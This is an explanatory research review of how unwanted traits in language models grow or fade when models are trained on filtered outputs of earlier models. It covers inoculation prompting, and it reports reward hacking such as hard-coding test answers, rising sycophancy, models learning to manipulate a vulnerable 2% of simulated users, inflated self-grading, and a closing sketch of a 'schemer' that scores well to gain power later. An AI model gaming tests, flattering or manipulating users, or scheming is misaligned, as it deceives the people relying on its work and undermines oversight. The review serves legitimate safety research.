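The most likely explanation is the reasoning in the kept solutions. Half of them mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. In one case, a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model's reasoning included the option of adding a condition to work around the mistake, but the program it then wrote was correct. The model produced such reasoning in response to an instruction in the system prompt. Fine-tuning with the prompt removed teaches it to reason this way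 without being instructed to, and a model that reasons about hacking more often may also hack more often.

Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on the same GPT-4o-mini solutions. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot before training. For those two, practice in giving honest answers probably outweighed practice in thinking about hacks. In every model, though, removing the prompt led to more hacking than leaving it in. Subliminal learning depends on the two models having the same origin, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It may still have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

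Readers of the post objected that the labels were perfect only for the final answers, and that a filter that also read the reasoning would have thrown out many of the examples. Of ten solutions picked at random, Azarbal judged two suspicious and one borderline. Readers also suggested that training on the programs alone would be more informative, because if hacking still rose, the reasoning could not be the cause. Azarbal agreed that this was worth doing.

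Another objection was that removing hacks leaves mostly problems on which hacking is unnatural, where even mentioning the tests suggests the model is inclined to hack. Sampling ten solutions per problem reduces this bias, because most problems then have at least one honest solution to keep. With many more training steps, the honest answers might also outweigh the effect, but the experiment didn't test this.

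In the post's most striking comparison, training on honest solutions with the prompt removed led to nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on nothing but hacks. This comparison is also the least convincing, because the ordinary training kept the prompt that asked for hacks, so the model could have learned to hack only when told to. The researchers say their mechanism is almost certainly not why current commercial models hack.

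It could still matter for filtered fine-tuning, because developers often sample with one prompt and train with another. STaR does this by design when it removes the hint from a rationalized solution. Any habit that a sampling prompt brings out could then pass to the next model. For example, if OpenAI reused Nerdy outputs without the Nerdy prompt, the next model would have learned to use the style by default. The company doesn't say whether it did this.

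### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting can keep a model from inheriting an unwanted trait from its training outputs. Developers leave the outputs as they are but add a request for the trait to the training prompts, then use the trained model without that request. Two groups introduced the method in October 2025.

In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on grade-school mathematics problems whose answers they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals when answering unrelated questions. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish," the model answered unrelated questions in English, still often in capitals. When the training prompts asked for capitals instead, it learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals. A filter could not have separated the two traits,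 because every training answer had both.

Their explanation is that asking for the trait in the prompt makes it less surprising, so training has less to change. During fine-tuning, the push on a token's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. Suppose a kept answer opens with praise. If the model gives praise a 10% probability under the ordinary prompt, $1-p$ is 0.9. If the prompt asks for praise and the probability is 90%, $1-p$ is 0.1, so the push is one-ninth as strong.

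Some of the evidence supports this account. Prompts that described the trait worked as inoculations, while similar prompts that didn't describe it had little effect. Tan and colleagues also taught a model new associations, such as that a character called Alice writes in capitals. Prompts that relied on one of these associations worked only after the model had learned it.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on flawed training data more like what a bad filter would keep. In the most extreme case, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on programming solutions that were all hacks, written to pass only the visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training. It had apparently learned Python and instruction-following from the hacks without learning to hack. Instructions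 unrelated to the hacking, such as not to write in C#, worked much worse.

The method also reduced the effect of a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, sycophancy about mathematics, and harassment in replies to Reddit posts. Small changes in wording could matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing a prompt by measuring how strongly each candidate brings out the trait before training. In four cases, this measure correlated with how well the prompt worked, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The measure failed for the model trained on hacks, because none of the prompts made that model hack before training.

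Developers can combine prompts for sampling and training in several ways:

| Method | Prompt when the model writes the outputs | Prompt in training | Effect on the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filtered fine-tuning | Neutral | Neutral | Depends on the filter |
| Azarbal and colleagues' experiment | Encourages the trait | Neutral | More common in models that rarely hack |
| Recontextualization as a remedy | Discourages the trait | Permits the trait | Meant to make it rarer |
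| Inoculation prompting | Neutral, or outputs from another source | Requests the trait | Usually rarer |

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used inoculation prompting in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. The paper says the method only partially protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. This agrees with the test-overwriting experiment in *Steering RL Training*, where results varied widely with the prompt's wording.

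### Prompts that bring the trait back

An inoculated model may still have the trait and show it only in certain contexts. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave much more broadly, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that inoculation prompts prevented this broader misbehaviour on ordinary questions. But it returned when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt in form, even if the new prompt was harmless or meant the opposite.

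The problem was smaller, but still present, when the training outputs came from the model itself or included reasoning. Filtered fine-tuning usually trains a model on its own outputs, so inoculation might leave fewer triggers there than it did in most of these experiments.

Diluting bad data with good data can hide a trait in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, compared with 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer in a Python template. In another experiment, 20% of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, and never to someone bored on a road trip.

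The goblins, by contrast, spread to prompts that had nothing to do with the Nerdy personality, possibly because the safe recipes taught the model when not to show the bad behaviour, while nothing in OpenAI's training discouraged goblins elsewhere. Developers looking for an inherited trait should test the model both on prompts that resemble the training data and on ordinary ones.

Africa and Holmes tried to remove the trigger itself. Any user can type an inoculation prompt in plain English, so they replaced it with a new token. They trained the token to stand for the unwanted trait, using about a thousand pairs of answers, one with the trait and one without. They used the token as the inoculation prompt during fine-tuning and deleted it before release so that nobody could type it. The table gives results for Qwen3.6-27B under prompts that did not ask for the trait. Both inoculation methods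 also mixed in clean examples.

| Trait | No inoculation | English prompt | Deleted token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming a metric (score out of 100) | 78.4 | 16.9 | 15.4 |
| Hard-coding test answers | 96.3% | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Agreeing with a wrong answer | 29.8% | 17.7% | 27.4% |
| Harassment (score out of 100) | 24.7 | 18.2 | 20.2 |

Both methods greatly reduced the two kinds of reward hacking, but the deleted token did little against sycophancy. The deleted token worked better than the English inoculation prompt when a user typed that prompt or something close to it. In that case, the model trained with the English prompt hard-coded answers 75.6% of the time, compared with 29.7% for the model trained with the deleted token. Before any fine-tuning, the model did so 31.5% of the time when asked.

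Deleting the token hides the behaviour without erasing it. With access to the weights, Africa and Holmes found strange strings of text that partly restored the trait in two of three models, though not in Qwen. They also tested a method that stores what a model learns from flagged examples in separate weights, then deletes those weights. Less of the trait remained, but Qwen and Gemma models trained on extreme-sports advice lost more of the useful behaviour in the same data.

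All these fine-tuning experiments trained on a fixed set of examples, so how inoculation would work over several rounds is unknown. Developers could sample with ordinary prompts, filter the outputs, and add the request for the trait only during training. Even a small loss in copying could stop the spread of a trait that the filter favours only slightly. But Wichers and colleagues saw signs in two settings that protection weakens as training goes on, which would be a particular problem in a continued loop. Developers also have to know which trait to ask for, and OpenAI did not start counting mentions of goblins until users had complained about GPT-5.1.

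## Experiments on whether repeated rounds amplify traits

Few experiments have followed a trait through many rounds of training, and most of those used no filter. Roe and colleagues ran the broadest, with seven planted traits and more than a thousand models. The traits were superstitious optimism, a mystical, effusive tone they call "bliss", hopelessness, sycophancy, cynicism about human nature, pessimism about shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and "misalignment", which here meant reckless financial advice. They planted each trait with a small set of training examples, such as one for sycophancy that praises a user for replacing all their books with rocks.

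The judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored each new model's answers to 12 questions per trait, such as "When is the best time to start a new project?" The questions let a model show the trait but don't ask for it. Roe and colleagues set the threshold for amplification at 15 points to stay above the noise in the judge's scores. A trait whose score started above 85, or rose and fell within three rounds, could not meet this standard.

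### Copying without a filter

Two of the three kinds of training were plain imitation. In one, the latest model answered requests for advice, and the next model trained on the answers. In the other, models wrote free-form documents from neutral openings such as "Teenager wins national science competition," a setup closer to how AI-written web pages enter pre-training. Training normally restarted from the original model each round.

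The traits mostly held steady or faded. In the document runs, 12 of 270 trials (4%) showed amplification: five for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for misalignment. The clearest cases used only 30 documents per round, and with 50 the same traits held steady or declined. Chat training was just as sensitive to the amount of data. Superstitious optimism grew when it was planted with 24 examples and each round used 30 or 40 answers, but when it was planted with 26 examples it had almost vanished by the sixth round.

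Roe and colleagues then repeated selected chat runs with new random seeds. In one set, they kept the model with the planted trait and changed only the later rounds. In the other, they also planted the trait again from scratch.

| Trait | Amplified with the same planted model | Amplified after planting again |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness, restarted loop | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continued loop | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
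| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Superstitious optimism | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Pessimism about Nvidia | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

The right-hand column makes amplification look more fragile than it is. Roe and colleagues had searched for the smallest number of examples that would plant each trait to a given degree, and for hopelessness, two extra examples could take a model from showing hardly any to showing a lot. Many of the replanted models therefore began with almost no hopelessness to amplify. The middle column is a fairer test, and there amplification depended heavily on the trait. Hopelessness grew in 36 of 60 repeats, while the other traits combined grew in 7 of 110.

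With so few texts per round, drift alone would explain why a trait occasionally grows. It doesn't explain hopelessness well, because drift has no preferred direction and most repeats of the hopelessness experiment moved in the same direction. The amplified models got stuck repeating phrases such as "I'm sorry", so the trait may have risen because repetitive text is easy to copy and happens to sound hopeless.

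### Preference training

The third kind of training was direct preference optimization. In every pair of answers, the chosen one came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model, regardless of what the answers said. This set-up imitates users who always prefer the newest model. In the main version, each round started from the previous round's weights.

Here, superstitious optimism and bliss grew reliably across a wide range of settings, and in some runs became extreme. Cynicism about human nature rose moderately, and misalignment barely rose. The growth largely disappeared when each round restarted from the original model.

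Passing the weights from one round to the next wasn't enough by itself to amplify traits. Roe and colleagues also ran a continued loop on documents, without preference pairs, and found no amplification. In the chat experiments, hopelessness grew about as often in restarted loops as in continued ones. The amplification seems to have come from combining continued weights with a constant push away from the original model.

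A short calculation shows why the combination matters. Suppose a pair contains answers $y$ and $y'$, one from the latest model $p$ and the other from the original model $p_0$. The odds that $y$ is the one from the latest model are

$$\frac{p(y)\,p_0(y')}{p(y')\,p_0(y)}$$

Direct preference optimization adjusts the new model $\pi$ until

$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{start}}(y)} - \log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\mathrm{start}}(y')}\right]$$

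matches the logarithm of those odds. Here $\pi_{\mathrm{start}}$ is the model that the round starts from, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the new model to it. At the optimum,

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{start}}(y)\left(\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Now let $d_t$ be the difference between the log-odds of the trait in round $t$ and in the original model. Real training is too short to reach the optimum, so write $k$ for the multiple of the existing difference that a round actually adds. Then

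$$d_{t+1} = (1+k)\,d_t \quad\text{(continued)}, \qquad d_{t+1} = k\,d_t \quad\text{(restarted)}$$

The difference always grows in a continued loop, but in a restarted loop it grows only if $k$ is above 1. For example, suppose a model praises the question in 10% of its answers, and planting the habit raises that to 15%. With $k = 0.5$, five continued rounds raise it to 79%, while five restarted rounds bring it back to about 10%.

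Restarting would therefore no longer prevent amplification if each round trained the model hard enough. Roe and colleagues saw growth in only one restarted configuration, which kept the learning rate high throughout and used a large dataset in each round. Even in that configuration, the scores stopped rising after the second round.

However, the formula is probably too simple. In another version of the continued loop, the rejected answers came from the model two rounds back. With $k$ below 1, the formula implies that each gain should then be smaller than the last, but Roe and colleagues still found reliable amplification.

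### The loss of coherence

When a trait grew in the imitation runs, the quality of the text usually collapsed. By the last rounds, the luckiest-sounding model wrote almost only luck-related emojis. Roe and colleagues regard this as a natural defence, since developers would notice such a model and nobody would want to use it.

The defence was weaker in preference training. Judged coherence often stayed high, although sentences had become much shorter by the fourth round. Roe and colleagues also found that the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, rose along with the trait. This suggests that the models expressed the trait in more ways instead of repeating a single phrase. In the three runs where coherence fell sharply, the branching factor fell too.

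Sycophancy was an exception even under plain imitation. The amplified models relied on stock phrases of praise and encouraged users who planned to stop taking medication or replace surgery with essential oils. The models remained fluent, so a quick check for broken text might well miss the problem.

The trade-off may also be weaker in a filtered loop. In these runs, incoherent outputs reached the next model's training data, but most filters would reject them.

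Roe and colleagues acknowledge that they used small datasets, single-turn prompts and only two model families, Qwen3 and Llama 3. Twelve questions can't cover every way a trait might appear, and the judge's scores are noisy. They think their open-ended prompts made amplification more likely, because such prompts leave a lot of room for a model's personality to show.

### Political and gender bias

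An earlier experiment found much steadier growth. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 1,518 American news articles split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then rewrote the articles in blocks of 64 tokens, the next model trained on the results, and so on for ten rounds. A separate classifier labelled each article's political leaning.

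Before this training, GPT-2 already wrote right-leaning articles 46.8% of the time and left-leaning ones about 5% of the time. Training on the balanced articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%. It climbed to 67.6% in the sixth round and then levelled off. In one article about immigration, "undocumented" immigrants became "illegal" ones after the first round.

Wang and colleagues used no filter, but they always took the model's most likely next token instead of sampling, which exaggerates existing leanings even more than a low temperature does. The text also got worse over the rounds and was largely incoherent by the tenth. The classifier was trained on real news, so its labels for those late articles are less reliable.

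Mixing in a random 10% of the real articles each round prevented the deterioration and left the right-leaning share at 41.9% after ten rounds. Keeping all earlier data left it at 42.7%. In a second set-up, the starting articles were all centrist, and the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2% even with real articles in the mix. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that real data does not always stop bias from growing. But those real articles were all centrist, so mixing them in would push the model toward the centre.

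They also argue that bias and deterioration have different causes inside the model. Weight changes correlated with bias in 3,243 of 9,216 neurons, with text quality in 1,033, and with both in 389. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 364 neurons, so the overlap is consistent with unrelated causes. However, correlations can't show what causes bias or deterioration.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, used a more recent model and ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.9. They trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on 27,752 professional biographies, then on biographies that it and its successors wrote over five rounds. In one version of the experiment, the model completed the first 30 tokens of a real biography. In the other, it wrote a whole biography after seeing three real ones.

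The test measured whether each model could recognise a person's profession from a real biography. The table gives the squared difference between the success rates for men and for women, averaged across professions, so a higher score means a larger gap.

| Round | Continued, completing biographies | Continued, writing whole ones | Restarted, completing biographies | Restarted, writing whole ones |
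|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows in both kinds of loop and more strongly in continued ones. However, it grew more strongly in continued loops only when the models completed real biographies. When the models wrote whole biographies, bias in the continued loop ended close to its starting level. The model in that loop may have become too weak to show a clear gap, because its score on a four-option general knowledge test had fallen to 24.6%, about the level of guessing.

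Much of the increase came in the first round, and the restarted loop that completed biographies showed no clear trend after that. This looks more like a single shift than compounding growth. The increase is still worrying for developers because it appeared in all four versions while the general-knowledge score fell by less than two points.

### Models that grade their own work

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied models that repeatedly revise their own answers. A model translated a sentence, graded the translation, and rewrote it using its own feedback. It kept a new version only if it gave that version a higher grade. The weights never changed, although Roe and colleagues cite the study as an experiment on training.

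Self-bias here means the average amount by which a model's grade exceeds the true quality:

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\text{own grade}_i - \text{true grade}_i\right)$$

GPT-4 and Gemini graded their own translations from Yoruba on a scale from −25 to 0, and their bias was measured against a human rater's grades. Over ten revisions, GPT-4's bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, while the translations did not measurably improve. In one example, the original sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic. GPT-4 first wrote about four rats that had developed diabetes, and both it and the human rater graded this −11. Two revisions later, the translation still mentioned the rats and the diabetes, and the human grade was still −11, but GPT-4 now graded it as perfect.

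Xu and colleagues also had models grade several translations and choose the best, which is the selection step in a self-rewarding loop. LLaMA2-7B's bias was 8.8 with one sample, 19.8 with eight, and 20.9 with 32.

These increases don't by themselves show that a model prefers its own writing, because the highest of 32 noisy grades tends to be too high, and keeping only the revisions that raise the grade has the same effect. Better evidence comes from a test in which models paraphrased another system's translations. The paraphrases were worse than the originals, but the models' grades didn't reflect the decline. Accurate outside feedback reduced the bias and led to real improvements.

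### Why the results differ

In Roe and colleagues' imitation runs, outputs with the trait had no advantage. The selection term in the Price equation was therefore zero, and the trait could change only through imperfect copying or random drift. A trait that holds steady in these runs could still spread under a filter that favours it. The preference runs, by contrast, applied selection pressure in the same direction every round, and Wang and colleagues' way of choosing tokens did something similar.

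The traits also differed. Roe and colleagues mostly planted habits that the original model rarely showed, so each restart worked against them. Wang and colleagues and Proskurina and colleagues measured leanings that the models already had. Copying errors can strengthen a trait that a model produces easily, as in Ren and colleagues' theory. Regular verb forms spread this way in Guo and colleagues' unfiltered loop, and not only in English. Over ten rounds, the share of regular forms rose from 48% to 70% in German and from 71% to 91% in Turkish, although each round restarted.

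Unfiltered training can also weaken a trait, so a filtered run needs an unfiltered one for comparison. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, planted several kinds of misbehaviour in open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained each of 108 such models for one round using seven methods meant to make a model's answers more consistent. One method keeps whichever of three answers the model is most confident about.

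Reward hacking and broad misbehaviour usually declined, while sycophancy usually grew. Sycophancy fell in 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. Training on the model's own outputs without selection accounted for much of the decline in reward hacking and broad misbehaviour. Selection and revision contributed to the growth of sycophancy.

Africa and Mani also prove that picking the highest-scoring of several outputs amplifies a trait if outputs with higher scores are always at least as likely to have it. The effect then grows with the number of outputs. When this condition fails, whether selection amplifies or reduces the trait can depend on the number of outputs, as Shapira and colleagues' formula implies.

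The studies of answer length by Liu and colleagues and by Ren and colleagues come closest to varying a filter's preference over several rounds. Both limited growth in length by making the filter favour shorter answers, but neither included a grader with no preference about length, so neither shows how much answers would have grown through copying alone.

### An experiment that would test selection directly

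A direct test would keep the model, the prompts, the trait and the number of training texts fixed, and vary only how strongly the filter favours the trait. Praise at the start of an answer would be a convenient trait because a program can detect it and it doesn't affect whether the answer is right. The filter could pass answers at random, with one probability for those that open with praise and another for the rest. The researchers would then sample the same number of passing answers for training in each condition, because the number of texts alone changed the outcome in Roe and colleagues' runs.

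Three filters would be enough to start. An unbiased filter would pass half of all answers. A weakly biased one would pass 60% of answers with praise and 50% of the others, and a strongly biased one would pass 80% of answers with praise and 40% of the others. Each filter would run in both a restarted and a continued loop. The researchers should also compare a habit the original model already has with one they add, because restarting moves the two habits toward different levels.

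The table gives the expected share of answers that praise the question after ten rounds, if each round moves the model 80% of the way to its training data. The existing habit starts at 10%, and the planted one at 40% in a model that originally never praised the question.

| Filter | Existing habit, restarted | Existing habit, continued | Planted habit, restarted | Planted habit, continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
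| Unbiased | 10% | 10% | 4% | 40% |
| Weakly biased | 20% | 33% | 16% | 74% |
| Strongly biased | 64% | 96% | 60% | 99% |

In a restarted loop, the weakly biased filter can't sustain the planted habit. When the habit is rare, each round multiplies its share by about 0.8 times the ratio of the two pass rates. With a ratio of 1.2, each round multiplies the share by about 0.96, so the habit slowly dies out. With a ratio above 1.25, the habit would persist.

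These figures depend heavily on how closely models copy. At 80%, a planted trait in an unfiltered restarted loop would lose almost 99% of its strength in 20 rounds. In Roe and colleagues' larger runs, bliss persisted for that long, which suggests much closer copying, although a judge's scores aren't the same as shares of answers. Near-perfect copying would keep traits stable without a filter, but it would also let a small bias build up, so even the weakly biased filter would make praise more common in a restarted loop.

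Each condition would need about ten repeats with new random seeds. The researchers should plant the habit again for each repeat and confirm that it took hold before starting the loop. Twelve conditions with ten rounds and ten repeats would require 1,200 trained models, about the scale of Roe and colleagues' study. In further runs, the researchers could discard incoherent answers before applying the filter, to see whether traits can grow without ruining the text.

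Preference training would need its own version of the experiment. Both answers in a pair should come from the same model, because always choosing the newest model's answers favours everything that distinguishes that model, including the trait. The label would be chosen at random in one condition and with a slight or strong bias toward praise in the others.

The filter's bias could also be concentrated on a few prompts. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning with simulated users, only 2% of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A selection experiment should therefore include a filter that strongly favours praise on 2% of prompts and not at all on the rest, with results for those prompts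 reported separately. Otherwise, praise could become almost universal on those prompts while its overall share rose by only about two percentage points.

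## Whether the loop is natural selection, and whether it produces goals

To count as natural selection, a process must involve reproduction as well as fit the Price equation. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) describes reproduction as the making of a new individual, mainly by particular earlier individuals of the same kind. In the training loop, the individual could be an output, a behaviour pattern or a whole model, but none of these fully fits the description.

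### What reproduces

A sampled output is a new individual of the same kind as the outputs in the training data, but it has no identifiable parents, because thousands of kept texts may each have slightly influenced a new solution to 347 × 28. Godfrey-Smith requires that one can tell roughly which individual came from which. The lack of a physical link is not a problem, since retroviruses clearly evolve even though they contribute no material to their offspring, which the infected cell builds from its own supplies.

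A behaviour pattern has a clearer ancestry. The habit of checking a sum exists as a computation in one model, then as sentences in the kept solutions, then as a computation in the next model. Many living things also alternate between forms, such as ferns, whose spores grow into small, flat plants that look nothing like a fern but produce ferns again. The comparison works best for a restarted loop. In a continued loop, the habit stays in the weights and training strengthens it, which is closer to growth, as when an aspen grove sends up new trunks from one root system. Even in a restarted loop, the original model may already have the habit in a weaker form. Prions are a similar case, and Godfrey-Smith considers it very dubious that they reproduce, because these misfolded proteins only reshape proteins that already exist.

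A whole model has an obvious parent, but in most loops each round trains one model, which replaces the old one. The models therefore don't multiply, and with only one at a time, there are no differences among them to select. Developers do select among models when they train several versions and choose one to release, but these populations are tiny.

Behaviour patterns seem the best candidates, if something resembling reproduction is enough, as Godfrey-Smith thinks it is. Biologists disagree about whether the plants that grow from a strawberry's runners are offspring or parts of the old plant, but strawberries can evolve either way if these plants vary and pass on their differences. In his earlier paper on the conditions for selection, Godfrey-Smith also rejects the view that evolution needs faithful replicators, so imperfect copying doesn't disqualify the loop. Leaving out the training step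 would disqualify it, because picking the best of 32 answers for a user and then discarding all of them is culling, which he regards as only part of natural selection.

### Where the loop scores high and low

*Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* places populations on a spectrum from paradigm cases to marginal ones. The table applies five of the book's criteria, as Burian's (2010) review describes them, to the loop.

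| Feature of a population | Score in the training loop |
|---|---|
| Variation among individuals | High in early rounds, lower once the kept outputs become alike |
| Heredity | High for habits that come easily to the model, often lower for planted ones in a restarted loop |
| Smoothness: small changes in an individual have small effects on its success | High with partial credit or a reward model, low with a pass/fail test, where one wrong character can sink a program |
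| Success depends on the individual's own features, not on luck or circumstances | High among answers to one problem, lower across problems of unequal difficulty, zero with a random filter |
| Competition between individuals | Strong when a ranking filter keeps one answer in 32, weak when a checker keeps every correct answer |

According to Burian, a paradigm case of natural selection has high heredity, a smooth relation between features and success, and success that depends on the individual's own features. A loop that ranks many answers to each prompt with a consistent reward model comes fairly close. If heredity is high but the other two are low, survival depends on circumstances, and the population drifts. Roe and colleagues' unfiltered runs with 30 documents per round were near that extreme. On this view, selection and drift differ in degree rather than being opposing forces, so a loop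 with an erratic judge and a few hundred kept texts falls somewhere between them.

*Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) argues that reproductive competition is a core attribute of such populations. Filtering with an answer checker seems to lack this competition when the number of correct solutions isn't capped, since one correct solution doesn't keep another out of the training set. But methods do compete during fine-tuning, because making one more likely on a problem makes the others less likely.

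### Deliberate selectors, shared weights and few rounds

Developers choose their filters on purpose, which makes the loop look more like breeding than natural selection. Godfrey-Smith sees no theoretical importance in that distinction, because preference and choice also play a causal role in many cases of natural selection. But intentions do change how long the selection pressure lasts. OpenAI removed a reward after discovering that it favoured goblins, whereas natural environments don't correct themselves in response to unwanted results.

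Developers also steer variation, for instance with hints. Godfrey-Smith allows this too, though he notes that selection may explain less when variation already points in a useful direction. In STaR's rationalization step, much of the push toward correct answers comes from the hint, before the filter acts.

The loop is simpler than most of biology in one respect. Lewontin tacitly assumes in his summary that all members of a generation live and reproduce at the same time, which is true of annual plants such as basil but not of people. It is also true of rounds of training, unless developers keep old data in the training set.

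The shared weights are a bigger difference, even though Frank's law covers a single set of weights as well as a population. Separate genomes can keep traits in separate lineages. Because a language model uses the same weights for every task, a trait can spread to prompts where the filter never favoured it, as creature words did in ChatGPT.

The loop can also pass on what a model discovers during an attempt. Frank describes a simplified version of a simulation by Hinton and Nowlan, in which individuals inherit a string of 20 bits and only one of about a million possible strings succeeds. Each individual may change its bits at random during its lifetime, but it passes on only the string it was born with. Learning still helps selection find the target, because individuals born with a string close to it reach it more often and so leave more copies. In filtered fine-tuning, by contrast, if a model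 makes a mistake, notices it and finds the right method, the kept text contains that method, and the next model can learn it directly.

Most published loops run for one to 20 rounds, which is very few for building anything complex. They still count as selection, because selection doesn't have to be cumulative. But pre-training supplies most of the structure they work on, so the filter mainly chooses among behaviours that a model can already produce, whereas evolution had to build its organisms.

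### Comparison with cultural transmission

A learner that generalizes from texts is more like a student than an enzyme copying DNA. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, argue that people reconstruct much of what they learn. A student taking notes corrects a lecturer's spelling error instead of preserving it. A child who hears the word "dog" while looking at a terrier can imitate the sound but has to infer the meaning. If learners reconstruct different inputs in similar ways, their results converge, an effect called cultural attraction. Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021), in *Culture without copying or selection*, argue that this convergence can produce and maintain culture by itself.

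The spread of "wringed" in Guo and colleagues' unfiltered loop looks like attraction, as does the pull toward the prior in iterated learning. Attraction can be strong enough to compete with a filter. Suppose a model turns 10% of irregular verb forms into regular ones each round, and 1% of regular forms into irregular ones. Without a filter, regular forms settle at 10/11, or 91%, whatever their share at the start. If a filter keeps irregular forms twice as often as regular ones, regular forms settle at about 20%, though someone who measured only the filter's preference would expect them to disappear.

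Claidière and colleagues treat selection as a special case of attraction and describe four nested frameworks. The broadest covers populations of items of different types. The second covers populations whose present mix depends on their past mix, the third those under selection, and the fourth those with true replicators. An unfiltered loop fits the second framework, and a useful filter moves it into the third.

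Unlike genes, cultural traits can come from peers and authorities as well as parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* points out that a trait can then spread even though it lowers its bearers' fitness. A model's training data may similarly include web pages, conversations and outputs from another company's models, and these sources could reintroduce a habit faster than the filter removes it.

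*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* notes that a sufficiently broad definition can make any cultural change Darwinian, so the question is whether the label is useful. For the loop, it helps calculate how a filter changes a trait's frequency, but cultural transmission is a better guide to what the learner adds.

### Whether training selects or reinforces

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) rejects the inference that a model trained long enough by keeping whatever scores well should come to aim for a high score. This much stronger claim also draws on the comparison with evolution, but evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly want other things. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red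 object around, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward.

Turner instead looks at how reward changes the network. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens responses such as recognizing trash and grabbing it. The button also causes the reward, but no thought about the button led to the action, so there is no such thought to strengthen. Likewise, if the room were blue, nobody would expect the robot to pursue blue walls.

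Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge on the highest possible reward, but the proofs assume that the agent keeps trying everything. In Turner's example, such an algorithm would eventually lead a person to travel across the world to take cocaine. Real agents don't explore that thoroughly. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* records the writer gwern's objection that a broad range of algorithms do make reward the target.

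Turner's essay originally described reward as strengthening the computations that led to it, but Turner withdrew this in November 2022 as untrue in general. The description can fail for filtered fine-tuning when each round restarts from the original model. The latest model writes the kept texts, but the developers train the original model on them, which may never have performed the computation that produced them. Training makes the texts more likely by whatever change in the weights achieves this most easily.

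The essay also does not settle what happens when training starts from a language model, which has already been trained on text about rewards and graders before any filtering. Turner has since dropped an argument that thoughts about reward would arise too late for training to strengthen them. If a model sometimes reasons about how a grader will judge its answer, the filter can keep outputs that contain this reasoning.

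### The behavioral selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, try to combine a starting bias with selection, in which a cognitive pattern gains influence through the behaviour it causes. They suggest measuring influence by removing the pattern and comparing the model's actions before and after. In a context $c$, this could be

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{without}}(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

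where $p$ gives the probabilities of the model's actions and $p_{\text{without}}$ gives them after the removal. They offer the formula as an illustration, since nobody has a reliable way to remove one pattern cleanly.

Their main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. If this reward alone determines which patterns survive training, three very different kinds of motivation can earn the maximum:

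- A fitness-seeker wants reward itself, or something close to it, such as keeping its influence over the model.
- A schemer wants something in the long run, say more paperclips, and scores well in order to have power later.
- A kludge is a bundle of narrower drives, such as passing every test (even the faulty ones) and pleasing the reward model.

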